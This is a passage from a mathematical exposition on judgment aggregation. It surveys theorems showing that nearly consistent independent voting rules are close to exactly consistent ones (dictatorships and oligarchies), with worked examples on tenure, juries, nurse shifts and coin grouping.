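If each issue may have its own function, the exception disappears. The rule that uses "and" on A and B and "or" on the conclusion is exactly consistent, and it is the oligarchy of voters 1 and 2 with the default answers 001. The hybrid is close to this rule when we measure each function's distance over the votes on its own issue. Chase and colleagues prove that every nearly consistent independent rule for a single conclusion is close, in this sense, to an exactly consistent one.

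A committee grants tenure to candidates with good research and either good teaching or good service. If its rule can return both yes and no on every issue, the only exactly consistent rules on Chase and Filmus's list are dictatorships. A rule that is far from constant and almost never contradicts itself must therefore nearly always agree with one member.

### Every agenda of yes/no questions

Alekseev and Filmus removed the restriction to premises and conclusions. Their result covers any agenda of yes/no questions and any distribution that gives every permitted combination of answers a positive probability. Each voter draws a combination from this distribution, independently of the other voters. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that if an independent rule gives an inconsistent outcome with probability at most δ, some independent and consistent rule differs from it on each issue with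 probability at most ε. For a given ε, δ depends on the agenda and the distribution but not on the number of voters.

The theorem covers the vault under any such distribution, which gives a further result about rules that apply a single function f to every issue. Suppose each voter answers 110 with probability 0.4 and each of the other three permitted combinations with probability 0.2. Each voter then votes yes on any given issue with probability 0.6, so the votes f receives have the same distribution on every issue. The nearby exactly consistent rule must therefore use nearly the same function on all three issues, which excludes every rule with fixed answers and every oligarchy with more than one member. So under this distribution, nearly consistent single-function rules are close to dictatorships, and the exception no longer applies.

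Alekseev and Filmus ask whether, in general, a nearly consistent rule that uses the same function on two issues with equal shares of yes votes must be close to an exactly consistent rule that also uses the same function on both. They prove that the answer is yes for several kinds of agenda, including parity agendas and the judges' agenda.

The proof resembles that of the triangle removal lemma in graph theory, which states that we can remove all the triangles from a graph that has few of them by deleting a few edges. For aggregation, the simplest case is the murder trial in which a juror may accept at most one of "the suspect had no knife" and "the suspect was the murderer". Let f and g be the functions for the two propositions.

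Let J be the bounded set of voters given by Jones's lemma, as in the proof for conjunctions. Each way J can vote on a proposition leaves a function of the other voters' votes. If that function still has an influential voter, which the lemma makes rare, or if it seldom returns yes, we replace it with a constant no. This changes few answers, and it creates no new inconsistency because the agenda always permits changing a yes to a no.

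Suppose the simplified rule still accepted both propositions at some profile. With J's votes fixed as in that profile, the remainders of f and g would each return yes reasonably often and have no influential voter. We can draw the other votes in two stages, first fixing most of them and leaving a random few jurors with one open vote each. By the "It Ain't Over" theorem, f and g would each still have a real chance of returning yes. These chances are independent because different jurors hold the open votes on the two propositions, so the original rule would accept both with some fixed positive probability. If the original rule's inconsistency index is below that probability, the simplified rule never accepts both propositions and is exactly consistent.

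On other agendas, changing a yes to a no can create a contradiction, so the proof instead chooses the replacement constants by drawing votes at random for most of the electorate and using the result. Parity relations cause a different difficulty, because Jones's lemma measures only influence that works through small groups of voters, and by that measure the parity rule of a whole electorate has no influential voters. Alekseev and Filmus therefore first prove the linearity theorem for arbitrary distributions, then replace the functions on issues linked by parity with exact parity rules, and then treat the remaining issues.

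| Agenda | Index that guarantees a distance of ε on each issue | Voters' distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more issues with a fixed parity | A constant × ε | Any with full support |
| Changing a yes to a no is always permitted | exp(−1/ε^C), up to a constant in the exponent | Any with full support |
| Every agenda of yes/no questions | One divided by a tower of exponentials | Any with full support |

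The tower comes from how the proof constructs J. The proof starts with a small set and, for each way its members can vote, adds a voter who still has influence. A set of s voters can vote in 2ˢ ways, so one round can add up to 2ˢ voters, and the next round starts from the larger set. When "no" is always a safe answer, the proof can instead question voters one at a time and use each answer to choose whom to question next, so any one sequence of answers involves far fewer voters.

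Alekseev and Filmus conjecture that the true dependence is polynomial "or even linear". A polynomial bound remains possible, but a linear bound is impossible for agendas in general. Keller's example rules it out for rankings, and the court with two subcommittees rules it out for conjunctions. Filmus describes the dependence in Mossel's theorem as linear, but this is true only of balanced rules like Kalai's.

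Nehama asked whether slightly relaxing independence and consistency allows new rules for any agenda. For yes/no questions under impartial culture, it does not in the limit. An independent rule that is close enough to consistent is close to one that is exactly independent and consistent, and Nehama's reduction extends this result to rules that are only nearly independent.

But at any tolerance a group would choose in practice, such as a contradiction in one case out of a hundred, the theorem's tower bound is too weak to rule out new rules. On the "not both" agenda, knowing that a rule is close to an exact rule is also not very informative, because a jury of five already has more than a billion exact rules.

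### More than two answers

When questions have three or more possible answers, Alekseev and Filmus need an extra condition. An agenda is *flexible* if, for each issue, some permitted combination of answers stays permitted however we change the answer to that issue. For example, suppose astronomers must sort four bodies into three categories and leave no category empty. This agenda is flexible because, for any body, the other three can fill the categories, and that body can then go in any of them.

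For yes/no questions, the proof does not need flexibility because parity relations are the only serious obstacle, and the linearity theorem handles them. No comparable result is known for questions with more than two possible answers. The simplest agenda the method cannot handle has three issues with possible answers 0, 1 and 2, and allows every combination whose sum is not divisible by 3. Alekseev and Filmus conjecture that the theorem also holds for this agenda.

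Filmus applied the theorem to classification in 2026. Suppose there are at least as many objects as categories, but not exactly two of each. Voters draw their classifications from a distribution that gives every permitted classification a positive probability and treats the categories alike. If the group rarely leaves a category empty, and no object goes to the same category nearly all the time, the group nearly follows one voter, up to a single renaming of the categories. The condition that no object's category is nearly fixed replaces sovereignty.

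Equal numbers of objects and categories need a separate proof because that agenda is not flexible. Suppose voters assign three nurses to a day, an evening and a night shift, one nurse to each. Under an exactly consistent rule, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that the group gives the night shift to each nurse. They add up to 1. The group must never give two nurses the same shift, and Filmus derives from this that 3p₁p₂ ≤ p₃, and likewise for the other pairs. Adding 3p₁p₂ ≤ p₃ and 3p₁p₃ ≤ p₂ gives

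3p₁(p₂ + p₃) ≤ p₂ + p₃.

So either p₂ and p₃ are both 0, and nurse 1 always gets the night shift, or p₁ is at most 1/3. The same is true of the other two nurses. If no nurse always gets the night shift, all three probabilities therefore equal 1/3, and the inequalities become equalities. This is possible only if one voter's assignments determine who gets the night shift.

Small errors change these steps only slightly. If the group's assignments fail at an ε share of profiles, each function is within Cε^(1/4) of an exact one, where the constant C depends on the number of categories but not on the number of voters. Unlike the tower bound, this bound could be informative for moderate values of ε if someone worked out C.

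Filmus's theorem on equivalence relations needs no flexibility condition because it concerns yes/no questions about whether each pair of objects belongs together. When three curators group three coins by workshop, each can submit any of five partitions, and majority voting on each pair breaks transitivity at 18 of the 125 profiles. Suppose a rule almost never breaks transitivity and joins each pair of objects more than an ε share of the time. If the distribution of voters' partitions treats all objects alike and gives every partition a positive probability, the rule is close to an oligarchy, possibly the empty one, which joins everything.

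As on the judges' agenda, the oligarchy cannot be large. If the five partitions are equally likely, each curator joins a given pair of coins with probability 2/5, so three curators all join it in 6.4 percent of profiles. If the oligarchy must join each pair more often than that, it has at most two members, however many curators vote.

The theorem for flexible agendas also applies when the group's answers have to satisfy different constraints from the voters', as when voters submit strict rankings and the group may leave comparisons undecided. Only the voters' agenda then has to be flexible. Strict rankings are flexible because any two candidates can be neighbors in a ranking, and swapping neighbors gives another ranking. Rules whose strict preferences are nearly always transitive are therefore close to rules whose strict preferences are always transitive. With the Pareto condition, the rules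 that are always transitive in this sense are the oligarchies. But the Pareto condition imposes no restriction under approximation, and Filmus has no general classification of the rules without it when the group and the voters face different constraints.
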